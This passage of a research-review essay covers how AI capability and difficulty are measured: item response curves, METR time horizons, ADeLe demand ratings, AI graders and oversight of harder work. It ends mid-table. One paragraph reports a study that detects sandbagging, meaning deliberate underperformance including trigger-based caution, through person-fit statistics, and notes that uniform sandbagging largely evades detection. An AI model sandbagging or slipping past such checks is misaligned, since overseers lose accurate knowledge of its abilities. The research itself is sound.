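Lewis thinks METR's time horizons have a similar problem. METR's suite combines very short software tasks with longer ones, and if the longer ones separate models more sharply, a single logistic curve fitted to both will have a slope somewhere in between. This could explain why the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 fell when Barry edited out its failures on short tasks, since the curve could then follow the steeper slope of the longer tasks.

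A later version of the index gives each model four abilities, roughly for abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, agent tasks and older question-answering tests. Each benchmark has a weight for each ability, so how fast its score rises depends on which ability improves. This version predicts held-out scores much better than one with a single capability. However, only 6% of the possible scores exist, and the average test-taker has about six. The fit needed extra assumptions, for example that experts are at least as able as ordinary people and that new releases tend to improve on old ones. Four of its ten runs still gave different positions for the human test-takers.

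Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, avoided missing scores by running 65 models on all 109,564 questions. Their statistical model has one general ability and several narrower ones. Given a new model's answers to 16 questions, it predicted that model's scores on 112 other tasks with an average error below seven percentage points. It did better than a version with only one ability, which is fairly strong evidence that more than one ability affects the scores, at least for the models they tested. Those excluded models that reason at length before answering.

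### Equal scores and different failures

A single ability score poorly describes how models perform on the safety benchmarks. Models that refuse more harmful requests also tend to refuse more harmless ones, so the test of unnecessary refusals had a correlation of about −0.7 with two of the main tests of harmful requests. One factor explained 47% of the variation between models across the eight benchmarks, while three explained 77%. A single success curve for "safety" would therefore mix successes and failures that have opposite causes.

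In *Diagnosing Model—Item Interactions in Language Model Benchmarks with LSIRM*, Luo, Jiang and colleagues (2026) analyzed 1,348 models' answers to 5,761 individual questions from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks. In the Rasch model, a more able model has a better chance on every question. LSIRM adds a map that gives each model and each question a position, and the log-odds that a model answers a question correctly fall with the distance between the two. Two models with equal ability can therefore do well on different questions.

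One pair was a variant of Microsoft's small Phi-3 model and a larger model trained on the outputs of DeepSeek-R1. They got 3,253 and 3,239 questions right, but on 2,158 questions only one of the two was right. Equally able test-takers also disagree by chance, so this alone isn't evidence against a single ability. Two independent copies of Sharp, the imaginary system with the steep curve, would disagree on 14% of their tasks, and two copies of Gradual on 45%. Luo and colleagues' pair disagreed on 37%, which a single ability could explain if the success curves were fairly gradual.

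The better evidence is that the disagreements follow a pattern. In a task called Web of Lies, a model named BgGPT got all 122 questions right when the answer was "Yes" and none of the 128 when it was "No". Another model did the opposite. If easy and hard questions are equally likely to have the answer "Yes", BgGPT's success curve is flat at about 49% because its answers are skewed towards "Yes", not because its skill holds steady on hard questions.

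Such tendencies greatly affect rankings across the full benchmark. When Luo and colleagues left out the estimated contribution of each model's answer preferences, the Phi-3 variant dropped from 396th to 814th, and the DeepSeek model rose from 344th to 97th. The map also improved predictions of held-out answers for a separate group of 100 models, even after the researchers accounted for the task and the correct answer, so some of the remaining differences between models are also systematic.

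When question difficulty is based on other models' failures, a system's accuracy falls sharply as difficulty rises if it tends to fail the same questions as those models, and gradually if its strengths are unusual.

### A scale without a natural unit

Lewis's main objection is that capability has no natural unit, so equal steps on Epoch's index, unlike degrees on a thermometer, may not represent equal changes. The logistic formula sets the spacing. On a logistic curve with a slope of 1, a rise from 50% to 73% and one from 88% to 95% each represent one unit of capability. On a straight line, the first rise represents more than three times as much capability as the second. Yet Ho and colleagues found that a straight line with cut-off ends fitted the benchmark scores as well as the logistic curve did. The choice of curve matters because re-spacing the scale can change which of two systems appears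 to drop more sharply.

Lewis also repeats a puzzle from the psychologist Joel Michell. If questions discriminated perfectly, every model above a question's threshold would answer it correctly and every model below would fail. The answers would then show the order of the thresholds but not the distances between them. An IRT scale gets its spacing from inconsistent answers, such as when a weaker model solves a question that a stronger one misses. The scale's unit therefore depends on the same inconsistency that makes performance decline gradually as questions get harder.

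The best reply relies on the Rasch model, in which one extra unit of ability multiplies the odds of success on every question by about 2.7, so anyone can check the unit's meaning in the answers. The general form of this argument in measurement theory is called a representation theorem. It shows that if observable comparisons satisfy certain conditions, there are numbers that preserve those comparisons. Stanford AIMS Lab stresses that the conditions are stated without numbers.

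Lewis accepts the reply in principle but sees two limits. The first is that real questions don't discriminate equally, which the safety study confirmed on all eight benchmarks. This is the more serious limit for measuring steepness, because the size of the unit then varies from question to question. The second is that even a perfect Rasch scale would measure how well models answer benchmark questions rather than capability in general. This matters less for steepness, because a success curve only describes success on a particular set of tasks.

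An analyst can avoid relying on the difficulty scale's unit by describing the drop between two fixed groups of questions. "Success falls from 90% on these questions to 20% on those" remains true however we stretch the scale, and it allows a fair comparison between systems that answered both groups. But comparing a drop in law with a drop in chemistry requires an outside measure that applies to both subjects, such as the time humans take, which *BRIDGE* used.

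### Slopes for individual AI systems

These fits can show that some questions separate models more sharply than others, and with enough models they can identify many of those questions. But none of them estimates a separate slope for each AI system, so they can't show that one system's performance declines more steeply than another's.

The data could support such an estimate. Suppose a system has a slope of 1 and the questions' difficulties have a standard deviation of 1.5 around its ability. If the difficulties were known exactly and the questions were unrelated, 5,000 answers would give a standard error of about 0.03 for the slope. With 228 answers, the number of tasks in METR's suite, it would be about 0.14. Large exam-style benchmarks could therefore detect differences in slope that METR's data would miss. Researchers could test for these differences as Barry did, by checking whether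 separate slopes improve predictions of held-out answers.

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues use a related statistic, called person fit, to look for sandbagging, which means deliberately behaving differently in a test. It measures how probable a model's pattern of answers is, given its ability. A model gets a low value if it fails easy questions and passes hard ones, or if its performance falls unusually gradually as questions get harder. The researchers told models to be extremely cautious on some or all HarmBench requests. With a cutoff that also flagged 10% of ordinary models, person fit detected 90% of cases where the caution applied to one category of harm and 97% where it depended on a trigger phrase. It detected only 35% of cases where models were cautious on every request, because their answers mostly resembled those of an ordinary, stricter model.

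A low person-fit value or a shallow slope can mean that a system's performance declines gradually as questions get harder, that it has unusual strengths, or that it is sandbagging. Refitting the slope within a single subject would help distinguish the first two. If the slope is much steeper there, the shallow overall slope came mainly from uneven strengths across subjects.

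## Tasks rated by the abilities they demand

Estimates of a question's difficulty based on models' failures depend on which models took the test. As Lalor and colleagues point out, this method also can't estimate a new question's difficulty until several systems have tried it, so it can't predict which systems will answer it correctly. If evaluators instead rate how much knowledge and reasoning each question requires, they can place a new question on the scale before any system sees it. They can also draw a success curve for one system without testing any others.

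The most developed version of this approach is ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), which Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues presented in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025). They rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on 18 scales and tested 15 language models on the questions. *Nature* published the study in 2026, according to AlphaGalileo's *ADeLe predicts the success of AI*.

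### Scales and levels

Eleven of the scales cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and working out what other people think. Five cover knowledge: natural sciences, social sciences and humanities, formal sciences such as mathematics, applied sciences and professions, and everyday matters. The other two cover things that make a question harder without requiring more skill. "Volume" rises with the logarithm of the time a competent person needs, so human time is just one of the 18 scales. "Atypicality" is higher for questions that are unlikely to have appeared online or in textbooks, where a model could have memorised the answer. A separate score gives the chance that a guess will fail, which is 75% for a question with four options.

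Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5, which includes everything harder. The rubric for natural sciences follows the stages of education:

| Level | Education | Example of the knowledge required |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Elementary school | Living things need food, water and air |
| 2 | Middle school | The water cycle |
| 3 | High school | Newton's laws of motion |
| 4 | Undergraduate | Molecular orbital theory |
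| 5 | Graduate or beyond | The theoretical frameworks of string theory |

A question can have very different levels on different scales. One example in the rubrics asks for the smallest number of pieces that certain diagonals can cut a 2019-sided polygon into. It is rated level 5 for logical reasoning but level 1 for spatial reasoning, because the solver doesn't have to picture the polygon.

To make the scales comparable, Zhou and colleagues wanted each extra level to make success about ten times rarer among people. Nearly everyone should be able to answer a question at level 1, about one person in 100 at level 3 and one in 10,000 at level 5. They based this rule of thumb on education statistics and extended it to the other scales, but didn't check it by giving the questions to a sample of people.

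### Ratings by an AI system

GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, rated each question on each scale. It received the question and the scale's rubric, which has three examples for each level, then reasoned step by step and gave a whole number from 0 to 5. This produced 289,944 ratings.

To check them, five of the study's authors rated 50 questions per scale, with three people on each question. They discussed any question on which their ratings differed by two levels or more, and settled smaller differences by majority vote. They measured agreement with an index called r_WG:

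r_WG = 1 − (variance of the ratings / variance expected from random ratings)

The index is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. It averaged 0.83 among the people before they discussed their ratings, and 0.86 between GPT-4o and the consensus. On a six-level scale, 0.86 corresponds to a typical difference of about 0.9 levels.

Errors of this size would have little effect on a gradual curve but would hide a sharp drop. A system that answered every question up to some level and none beyond it would appear to have a slope of only about 2 per level. The raters also helped develop the scales, and they admitted that some of the hardest questions were beyond their expertise. Agreement between GPT-4o and independent specialists could therefore be lower.

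### A success curve from start to finish

One example is the curve for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B on the scale for knowledge of natural sciences. The first step is to leave out questions that demand a higher level of some other ability. If a question is at level 3 for natural sciences but level 4 for logic, the model might fail because of the logic, so the question doesn't count towards this curve. This leaves 3,785 questions, all between levels 2 and 5.

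The next step is to calculate the model's success rate at each level. It got 62% of all these questions right, but less than 40% of the 699 questions at level 5. A logistic curve fitted to the success rates crosses 50% at level 4.3, which is the model's ability on this scale:

log-odds of success = s × (4.3 − level)

Zhou and colleagues don't report the slope s, but the result at level 5 gives a rough minimum. A 40% success rate has log-odds of −0.41. If the curve passes close to the observed success rate, it falls by at least 0.41 over the 0.7 levels between 4.3 and 5, so the slope is at least 0.6 per level. The table compares that minimum with a slope of 1.

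| Level | Success with a slope of 0.6 | Success with a slope of 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 80% | 91% |
| 3 | 69% | 79% |
| 4 | 54% | 57% |
| 5 | 40% | 33% |

The model correctly answered about two thirds of the questions below level 5. Either slope could produce that figure, depending on how many questions are at each level.

Unlike an average score, the ability doesn't depend on how many hard questions the test contains. Repeating the level 5 questions 500 times would lower the average from 62% to below 40% but leave the success rate at each level, and the ability of 4.3, unchanged.

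The slope is more sensitive to the method. Zhou and colleagues add an imaginary result of 0% success at level 20 and give it half the total weight in the fit. This hardly matters for a curve with a slope of 0.6, which is already near zero at that level. But a curve with a slope of 0.1 and the same ability would still predict 17% success there, so the imaginary result makes it steeper. The imaginary result also strongly influences the curves of the best models, which still answer many level 5 questions correctly. Some of these models have abilities above 5, where there are no real questions to show how fast success falls.

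The choice of questions probably makes the curves steeper too. A question's other demands can be no higher than its natural science level, so a level 5 question can also require more logic, more reading and more time than a level 2 question. The slope reflects the combined effect of these demands, and the effect of scientific knowledge alone is probably smaller.

### Which scales are steep

The curves for attention and for "calibrating knowns and unknowns" (recognising the limits of one's knowledge) were steep and similar across models. Most crossed 50% between levels 3 and 4. The curves for knowledge of social sciences and humanities were flatter and differed widely between models. This comparison is based on the shapes of the plotted curves, as no slopes or margins of error were published.

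The flat curves for social sciences and humanities fit Carroll's hypothesis that people's success falls gradually on tests of knowledge. Noisy ratings might also explain them, since the human raters agreed least on this scale, with an index of 0.70 compared with 0.91 for attention. But GPT-4o's agreement with the consensus was 0.86 on both scales, so rating errors probably don't explain most of the difference unless the consensus was much less accurate for social sciences.

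On the scales for identifying relevant information and understanding other people's minds, reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 still had some success at the highest levels, while most other models levelled off at around level 4. The result for understanding minds is tentative because only about 300 questions required it. On spatial reasoning, the logistic curve fitted several models' results poorly, and few questions were at levels 1 and 2.

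### Predicting success on new questions

To test whether the ratings predict success, Zhou and colleagues trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, for each of the 15 models. Each forest used a question's 18 ratings and guessing score to predict the model's chance of answering correctly. They compared these forests with two predictors that used the question's text. One was Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model they fine-tuned for the task, and the other was a random forest that used word embeddings, which represent the meanings of words as numbers.

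The table shows the chance that a predictor gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen success than to a randomly chosen failure. This measure, called AUROC, is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect sorting. The averages give more weight to stronger models.

| New questions come from | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned Llama | Word embeddings |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same tasks | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.81 |
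| New tasks | 0.81 | 0.79 | 0.74 |
| New benchmarks | 0.75 | 0.69 | 0.48 |

The ratings have an advantage when the questions are unfamiliar. On new benchmarks, the probabilities predicted from the ratings were off by about 4 percentage points on average, compared with 12 for the fine-tuned model and 11 for the embeddings. Once the ratings existed, training the predictor for one model took 4 seconds on a laptop processor, whereas fine-tuning Llama took 300 hours on a graphics processor.

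Predictions for reasoning models worsened more on new benchmarks. The figure for o1 fell from 0.85 on familiar tasks to 0.71, while GPT-4o's fell from 0.88 to 0.83. Zhou and colleagues suggest that the test has too few questions hard enough for the best models, and they propose a second rubric, running from 5 to 10 and beyond, for questions that reach the top of the first. The shortage of hard questions is probably worse for current models, since o1 already got 84% of the questions right.

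Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary of the *Nature* study, reports about 88% accuracy in predicting how models such as GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 405B perform on new tasks. In the 2025 preprint, the AUROCs for these two models were 0.88 and 0.87, but only on questions from familiar tasks. An AUROC of 0.88 doesn't mean that 88% of the predictions are correct.

These predictions use the ratings but not the ability scores. Zhou and colleagues also tried a simple formula that subtracts the demand from the ability on each scale, converts each difference into a probability with a slope of 1, and averages the results. The best version reached 0.76 on the full set of questions. They didn't repeat it with each curve's own slope, which would have directly tested whether differences in steepness between the scales help predict success.

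Other researchers have started to build on the idea. *Scales++* (2025) uses GPT-4o and 16 of the scales to choose smaller test sets. Zhang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Scores*, label mathematics questions with the abilities they require, from a list of 35, and fit an item response model to the answers of 41 models. Their predictions for unseen questions had an AUROC of 0.77 to 0.86 across benchmarks. These figures aren't directly comparable with ADeLe's 0.75, because they come only from mathematics benchmarks, but they do support the idea that labelled abilities carry over to new tests. However, the labels only record whether a question needs an ability, and the difficulties still come from the models' answers.

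### Uneven levels, shared blind spots and combined demands

A slope per level is only meaningful if the levels are evenly spaced. Zhou and colleagues say that level 6 should be twice as demanding as level 3, and that doubling the demand should halve the log-odds of success. The logistic curve they fit doesn't have this property. With an ability of 4.3 and a slope of 0.6, the log-odds fall from 1.4 at level 2 to 0.2 at level 4, where halving would give 0.7.

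Uneven spacing matters most when comparing scales. If one level of attention covers twice as much real difficulty as one level of social science, the attention curve will look twice as steep for that reason alone. Researchers could test the intended spacing by giving a large sample of people questions from each level and checking whether success becomes ten times rarer with each step up.

An AI rater may also share the blind spots of the models it helps to test. If GPT-4o misses a trap in a question, it will give the question a low rating, and similar models may then get it wrong for the same reason. These failures on supposedly easy questions would make the curve flatter than the real demands would produce.

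GPT-4o was also one of the 15 tested models, and its success was the easiest to predict, even for the two predictors that never used its ratings. But GPT-4o had other roles that could have made its results easier to predict, whichever predictor was used. It flagged unclear questions and suspect answer keys for removal, and it was one of two AI graders that marked the answers. Zhou and colleagues then dropped about 12% of the remaining questions because the two graders didn't clearly agree on whether GPT-4o's own answer was right. Repeating the ratings with a different company's model would show how much the curves depend on GPT-4o.

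A question can also make several demands at once. If a system has an independent 80% chance of meeting each of three demands, its chance of meeting all three is 51%. Strength in one ability may compensate for weakness in another, but it often can't. A strong reasoner may still fail a chemistry question because it doesn't know the relevant reaction. A separate curve for each scale doesn't show how demands combine.

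Lalor and colleagues describe an older method that considers all the demands together, the linear logistic test model. Experts rate the demands q of each question, and the data determine how much weight w each one has:

difficulty = w₁q₁ + w₂q₂ + w₃q₃ + …

If this formula fits much worse than a Rasch model that estimates a separate difficulty for each question, the ratings are missing part of what makes the questions hard. The formula adds up the demands, so it can't represent the extra difficulty when two demands occur together.

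The ADeLe data provide some evidence that simply adding up the ratings isn't enough. Logistic regression, which adds them with fixed weights, had an AUROC of 0.71 on new benchmarks, while the random forest, which can account for combinations of ratings, had 0.75. The gap was larger for o1, at 0.61 versus 0.71. Uneven spacing between the levels of a scale could also cause the gap, because logistic regression treats every step as equal.

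### Failures on tasks that people find easy

Before ADeLe, Lexin Zhou led a study that used people's expectations to measure difficulty, *Larger and more instructable language models become less reliable* (Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues, 2024). The study tested 32 models released between 2020 and 2023 from the GPT, LLaMA and BLOOM families. Some were "raw" models trained only to continue text. Developers had adapted the others to follow instructions, often using human feedback.

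The models did five kinds of task, each with 15 natural phrasings of the request:

- adding numbers of up to 100 digits
- unscrambling anagrams of 3 to 20 letters
- naming the largest city within some distance of another
- answering science questions, from basic to graduate level
- transforming information, such as rearranging a timetable

For most of the tasks, Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues chose a simple feature that predicts how hard people expect a question to be, such as the number of letters in an anagram or carries in a sum. They then used a survey to convert that feature into a difficulty score, which is the percentage of people expected to fail. Unscrambling "efe" has a difficulty of 18, adding 24,427 and 7,120 has 35, and a 16-letter anagram has 97.

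Success fell as expected difficulty rose, and the two were strongly correlated for every model family and task except BLOOM on addition. Larger and adapted models got more answers right overall but still failed some of the easiest questions. No LLaMA model reached 60% correct on the easiest questions of any task, after an allowance for guessing on the multiple-choice science questions. GPT-4 outperformed GPT-3.5 mainly on questions of medium and high difficulty, with no clear improvement on easy ones. Results were almost perfect only for GPT-4 on easy science questions.

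The adapted models were right more often than the raw models and less sensitive to phrasing, so the title's "less reliable" doesn't mean less accurate. But they gave more wrong answers, because they were less likely to decline or to give a reply that wasn't an answer. Their successes also matched human expectations of difficulty less closely.

Failures on easy questions can make a sharp drop look gradual, as they did for Claude Opus 4.6 on METR's tasks. Suppose a model has an ability of 4 and a slope of 1 per level, but also fails 20% of the questions it would otherwise get right at every level. Its success rate is 76% at level 1 and 58% at level 3, so its log-odds of success fall by only 0.4 per level between those levels, instead of 1.

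Part of the mismatch may come from how difficulty is measured, because questions that people find easy may not be easy for a language model. An anagram's length, for example, indicates how hard people expect it to be, but may be a poor measure of what the model has to do. Rating questions by what they demand of a model might reclassify some of these failures as failures on harder questions. The mismatch would still matter to users, who have only their own expectations to guide them when deciding what to delegate.

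The evidence about later models is less systematic. Zhou, Schellaert and colleagues published dozens of examples of such problems in o1-preview, o1-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.1 405B, all released in 2024. They chose the examples to illustrate the problem, not to measure how often it occurs. In the ADeLe tests, many curves for a small reasoning model started well below 100% even at level 0. This was less common for GPT-4o, so failures on easy questions may become rarer as models improve.

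METR's results suggest the same, since recent models almost never fail its shortest tasks. But these results cover only software tasks, and METR measured their difficulty by how long they take people, rather than by how easy people expect them to be for AI.

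## AI graders and human supervision on harder work

When people delegate work to an AI system, the number of errors that reach them depends on how the success rates of both the system and its checker change as tasks get harder. The checker can be a person or an AI grader, which is an AI system that judges answers from people or other AI systems. Few studies have plotted a checker's success against difficulty. The most detailed one tested AI models that mark science students' short answers.

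### How AI graders decline on harder answers

*Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) tested 17 open models on two sets of expert-labelled student answers. SciEntsBank covers a broad range of science topics, while Beetle covers only basic electricity and electronics. Each model received the question, a reference answer and the student's answer, then chose one of five labels, such as "correct", "partially correct" or "contradictory".

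In this analysis the models are the test-takers and each student answer is an item. Its difficulty is how hard it is to mark, which can differ from how hard the question was for the student. The statistical model is a Rasch model with one addition:

log-odds of the right label = θ − b + u

Here θ is the grader's ability and b is the difficulty of the answer. The extra term u accounts for a grader doing unusually well or badly on all the answers to one question. Cong and colleagues estimated each ability from a whole dataset, but each difficulty from only 17 labels. When they split the graders into two halves, the two sets of difficulties correlated at 0.79. Answers tended to be harder to mark if they matched the reference answer poorly, seemed to contradict it or were unlike what other students wrote, but their length made little difference.

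The Rasch model gives every grader the same slope, so Cong and colleagues measured separately how steeply each one's accuracy fell. They sorted the answers into five equal groups by difficulty and fitted a straight line to each grader's accuracy across the groups. On Beetle, OpenChat 3.5 labelled 67% of the second-hardest group correctly, whereas Llama 3.1 8B was close to zero.

That difference could come from ability alone, because OpenChat was the most able grader on Beetle and higher ability shifts the whole curve. SciEntsBank provides better evidence because two graders swap ranks there. The figures for the easier answers follow from the published totals.

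| Grader | All answers | Easiest four fifths | Hardest fifth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B | 51% | 62% | 4% |
| OpenChat 3.5 | 45% | 52% | 16% |

Graders that declined steeply on one dataset usually did so on the other too, with a correlation of 0.84. Their overall accuracies correlated at only about 0.63, so the agreement isn't just due to some graders being better everywhere.

But the difficulties are estimated from the same 17 graders' mistakes so, as on the exam-style benchmarks, a grader with unusual mistakes will appear to decline gradually. The panel had four Qwen models and only one OpenChat model, which could make OpenChat's decline look gradual on both datasets. Cong and colleagues also didn't test whether giving each grader its own slope improves predictions, a test Barry ran on METR's data. The study is good evidence that graders with similar averages fail on different answers,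 but weaker evidence that their declines differ in steepness.

On the hardest fifth of SciEntsBank, the best of the five graders whose results Cong and colleagues describe got only 17% right, less than the 20% expected from choosing labels at random. The score is low partly because the hardest group consists of the answers that most graders got wrong. Graders chose "partially correct" more often when an answer was hard to mark, but they often labelled hard answers that really were partially correct as fully correct.

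### Stronger and newer graders

These graders were small, with at most 14 billion parameters, and some were old, such as OpenChat 3.5 from January 2024. *Quality-Conditioned Agreement in Automated Short Answer Scoring* (Gurin Schleifer, Ariely and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 on 304 answers to two biology questions, checking each answer for ten points. The models agreed well with an expert on very good and very bad answers but much less on partly correct ones, whereas a second human expert's agreement with the first was steady across all levels of quality. GPT-5.2 did no better than the older GPT-4o.

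Mathematical proofs are a harder test. *Hard2Verify* (Pandit, Xu and colleagues, 2025) compared 29 AI checkers with experts who had labeled 1,860 steps in AI-written solutions to recent olympiad-level problems. The best checker, GPT-5, averaged 87% across correct and incorrect steps. Weaker checkers marked almost every step as correct. Llama 3.3 70B had scored 58 out of 100 at finding the first error on an older, mostly easier benchmark, but scored only 2.5 here. Its results imply that it passed about 98% of the flawless solutions and located the first error in only about 1% of the flawed ones.

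Later models still miss errors when checking mathematical proofs. In *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?*, Naik, Shabadi and colleagues (2026) tested six models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and measured average accuracies of 77% to 88%. The smaller models' main weakness was accepting flawed proofs.

A reference solution usually helps AI graders. In Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026), *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, two human experts had an agreement score of 0.76, where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. The AI graders scored below 0.70 with a reference solution and marking scheme, and none exceeded 0.53 without them. This matters for oversight because people often have no reference solution for the work they most need help checking.

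*LLMs as Teaching Assistants for Mathematics Exam Grading* (Sapkota and Murshed, 2026) tested newer models, including ChatGPT 5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, on one exam taken by 28 students. The best correlation with human total marks was 0.58, from Gemini 3.1 Pro. Asking for more lenient marking brought every model's marks closer to the human ones, but it cut Gemini's correlation to 0.34. A grader can therefore have the right average strictness and still be poor at telling good work from bad.

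None of these studies of newer graders measures the difficulty of the work on a scale with a known unit, so they don't show how sharply performance falls as the work gets harder. They also predate the strongest models of late 2026.

### How many errors get through

An example shows why the grader's slope matters. Suppose a worker has ability 6 and slope 1, and a grader on the same scale has ability 4. The grader catches half of the worker's errors at difficulty 4, more on easier tasks and fewer on harder ones. If the two fail independently, then

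undetected errors = worker's error rate × share of errors the grader misses

The table gives undetected errors as a share of all work, for a steep grader and a gradual one.

| Difficulty | Worker's error rate | Undetected, grader slope 3 | Undetected, grader slope 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.8% | 0.004% | 0.5% |
| 3 | 4.7% | 0.2% | 1.8% |
| 4 | 12% | 6% | 6% |
| 5 | 27% | 26% | 17% |
| 6 | 50% | 50% | 37% |

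At difficulty 3, one level below its limit, the steep grader's log-odds of catching an error are 3 × (4 − 3) = 3, so it catches 95% of errors. At difficulty 5, its log-odds are −3 and it catches 5%. The gradual grader catches 62% of errors at difficulty 3 and 38% at difficulty 5. Between these two levels, the worker's error rate rises less than sixfold, but undetected errors rise more than a hundredfold with the steep grader and about ninefold with the gradual one.

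The steep grader's rejection rate is also misleading. It falls from 4.5% of the work at difficulty 3 to 1.3% at difficulty 5. Anyone watching it would think that quality had improved, when most of the errors were getting through. The gradual grader's rejection rate rises from 3% to 10%, which at least correctly suggests that quality is falling.

The example assumes that the grader accepts whatever it can't follow, like the weak checkers in *Hard2Verify*. A stricter grader could instead reject work it can't follow, which would block the errors but also some good work.

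Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Variation in Verification*, found some of this second behaviour when they had 15 models, mostly small, check one another's answers in mathematics, general knowledge and reasoning. The checkers rejected more correct answers on harder problems, partly because they often solved the problem themselves and compared the results, and their own solutions were more often wrong. Their ability to spot incorrect answers showed no clear trend with difficulty.

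Whether the grader caught an error depended much more on which model had made it. In mathematics, Qwen2.5-72B caught 68% of the errors made by Llama 3.1 8B, but only 17% of those made by the much stronger Qwen3-32B. Strong models make fewer obvious errors, such as contradicting themselves, so the errors that remain are harder to detect. At these rates, Qwen3-32B would have to make about 60% fewer errors than Llama 3.1 8B for the same number to go undetected.

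A single scale of task difficulty is therefore too simple for measuring checkers, because their success depends on how hard the error is to spot, and task difficulty is only a rough guide to that. Other researchers have left out task difficulty and modeled the success of oversight as a function of the gap in skill between the overseer and the system it oversees. The slope of that curve shows how quickly oversight weakens as the gap grows.

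In *Hard2Verify*, GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 each checked their own solutions. On most problems, the share of steps they judged correctly was larger than the share they had solved correctly. A checker that passed every step would only have matched the share solved correctly, so the models were catching some of their own errors. This suggests that a model can check harder work than it can do, which would move the checker's curve to the right.

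### Errors that worker and grader share

Multiplying the worker's and grader's failure rates gives the rate of undetected errors only if the two fail independently. Suppose a misconception they share causes a fifth of the worker's errors, and the grader always passes those. At difficulty 3, undetected errors with the steep grader rise from 0.2% to 1.1% of all work. At difficulty 5 they stay at about 26%, because the grader already misses nearly every error. Shared misconceptions therefore raise the rate of undetected errors most on work where the grader looks most reliable.

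The worker and grader can also fail on the same tasks without sharing a misconception. Suppose that half of the tasks rated 3 are really at difficulty 2 and half at 4. The worker then fails 6.9% of them on average, and the steep grader misses an average of 25% of errors across the two kinds of task. Multiplying these averages predicts that 1.7% of tasks will contain undetected errors. The true rate is 3.0%, because the worker makes most of its errors on the harder tasks, where the grader misses half. An evaluator who measures the worker and grader separately will therefore underestimate the risk unless the difficulty scale is very accurate.

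There is direct evidence that AI graders can be misled by the work they check. Naik and colleagues found that a checker sometimes repeated a proof's flawed reasoning and accepted it, and sometimes filled in a missing argument itself instead of marking the gap as an error. The evidence that models are especially likely to miss their own errors is weaker. Pandit and colleagues found that Gemini 2.5 Pro caught the smallest share of errors in its own solutions, but GPT-5 also had the most trouble finding Gemini's errors, so those errors may just be hard to find.

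A second checker helps most if it finds different cases difficult. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, compared human and AI ratings of 1,600 news summaries. They called a case hard to judge if its ratings were far from the predictions of a Rasch-type model, which accounted for the summary's quality and the raters' strictness. Three human experts and seven of the larger AI models agreed fairly well on which summaries were good (a correlation of 0.69), but very little on which cases were hard to judge (0.09).

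With three experts, chance disagreements alone would lower that figure. But the AI raters had systematically more trouble judging whether a summary was faithful to its source. In the full comparison, 75% of these judgements were hard for the AI raters, compared with 51% for the human raters. People could therefore add the most by checking facts against the source.

### Supervision on easy tasks and performance on hard ones

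*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) lists two approaches to work that is too hard for people to judge reliably. One is to train an AI system on easier work that people can check and hope that what it learns carries over to the harder work. The other is to split the hard work into parts that are easier to supervise.

*Revisiting Generalization Across Difficulty Levels* (Kordi, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) describes two studies from 2024 that encouraged this hope. Hase and colleagues found that models trained on easy questions often did about as well on hard ones as models trained on hard questions. Sun and colleagues found that training on easy problems did not necessarily make ordinary models better at harder ones, but could do so for reward models, which score other models' answers. Sun's result is more relevant to oversight than Hase's because a reward model is a kind of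 grader.

Kordi and colleagues reported less encouraging results. They used the results of more than 4,000 models on each of six benchmarks to estimate the difficulty of every question with the Rasch model. They sorted each benchmark's questions by difficulty into ten equal groups, trained a model on one group at a time and tested it on the other nine. They repeated this with seven models of 1 to 14 billion parameters.

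Training helped most on questions similar in difficulty to the training questions. On MMLU-Pro, a broad exam, a model trained on the easiest tenth did well on groups of similar difficulty, but its performance dropped quickly on the harder half. When the training and test questions differed greatly in difficulty, training sometimes made models worse. Training on the hardest questions in BIG-Bench Hard also lowered accuracy on the easy ones. Results varied between benchmarks. On GSM8K's school mathematics, the Qwen models showed moderate transfer between difficulty levels and the Llama models showed almost none.

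The difficulty scale may explain part of the disagreement with the earlier studies, which relied largely on human ideas of difficulty. Those ideas often don't match what models find hard. In one benchmark, the tenth of questions that were hardest for models included a third-grade question about what happens to a rolling ball when it is pushed in the direction it is already moving. A set of questions that people find easy therefore probably contains some that models find hard, so for a model trained on it, the test questions are less of a step up in difficulty. This is mildly encouraging for human supervision, because people can label some examples that are hard for the model, but it doesn't help with work that people can't judge at all.

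The training method may matter as much as the scale. Kordi and colleagues used only supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to reproduce given answers. *Can Large Language Models Generalize Procedures Across Representations?* (2026) compared several methods on planning-type problems and found that training on easy cases improved performance on hard ones with every method except plain supervised fine-tuning. Kordi and colleagues also had small question groups for some benchmarks. ARC, for example, had only 117 questions per group and showed almost no gain at any distance, so there was little learning to carry over.

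Training on a mixture of difficulties seems safer than training on either extreme. In *Every Coin Has Two Sides* (2026), models that learned from a stronger model's feedback on only very easy or only very hard mathematics generally did worse than those trained on a varied set. But people can supply that mixture only up to the difficulty they can judge. Kordi and colleagues trained models to answer questions rather than grade answers, so their results don't show how much training a grader on answers people can check would raise the difficulty it can handle.

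## What steep and gradual drops mean for deployment

Suppose two AI systems both have a 50% time horizon of 8 hours. One system's performance drops steeply, with a slope of 1.2 per doubling of human time, twice the shared slope in METR's software data. The other's drops gradually, with a slope of 0.4, about the same as in METR's own curve for Claude Opus 4.6.

| Human time | Steep system | Gradual system |
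|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 99.8% | 88% |
| 1 hour | 97% | 77% |
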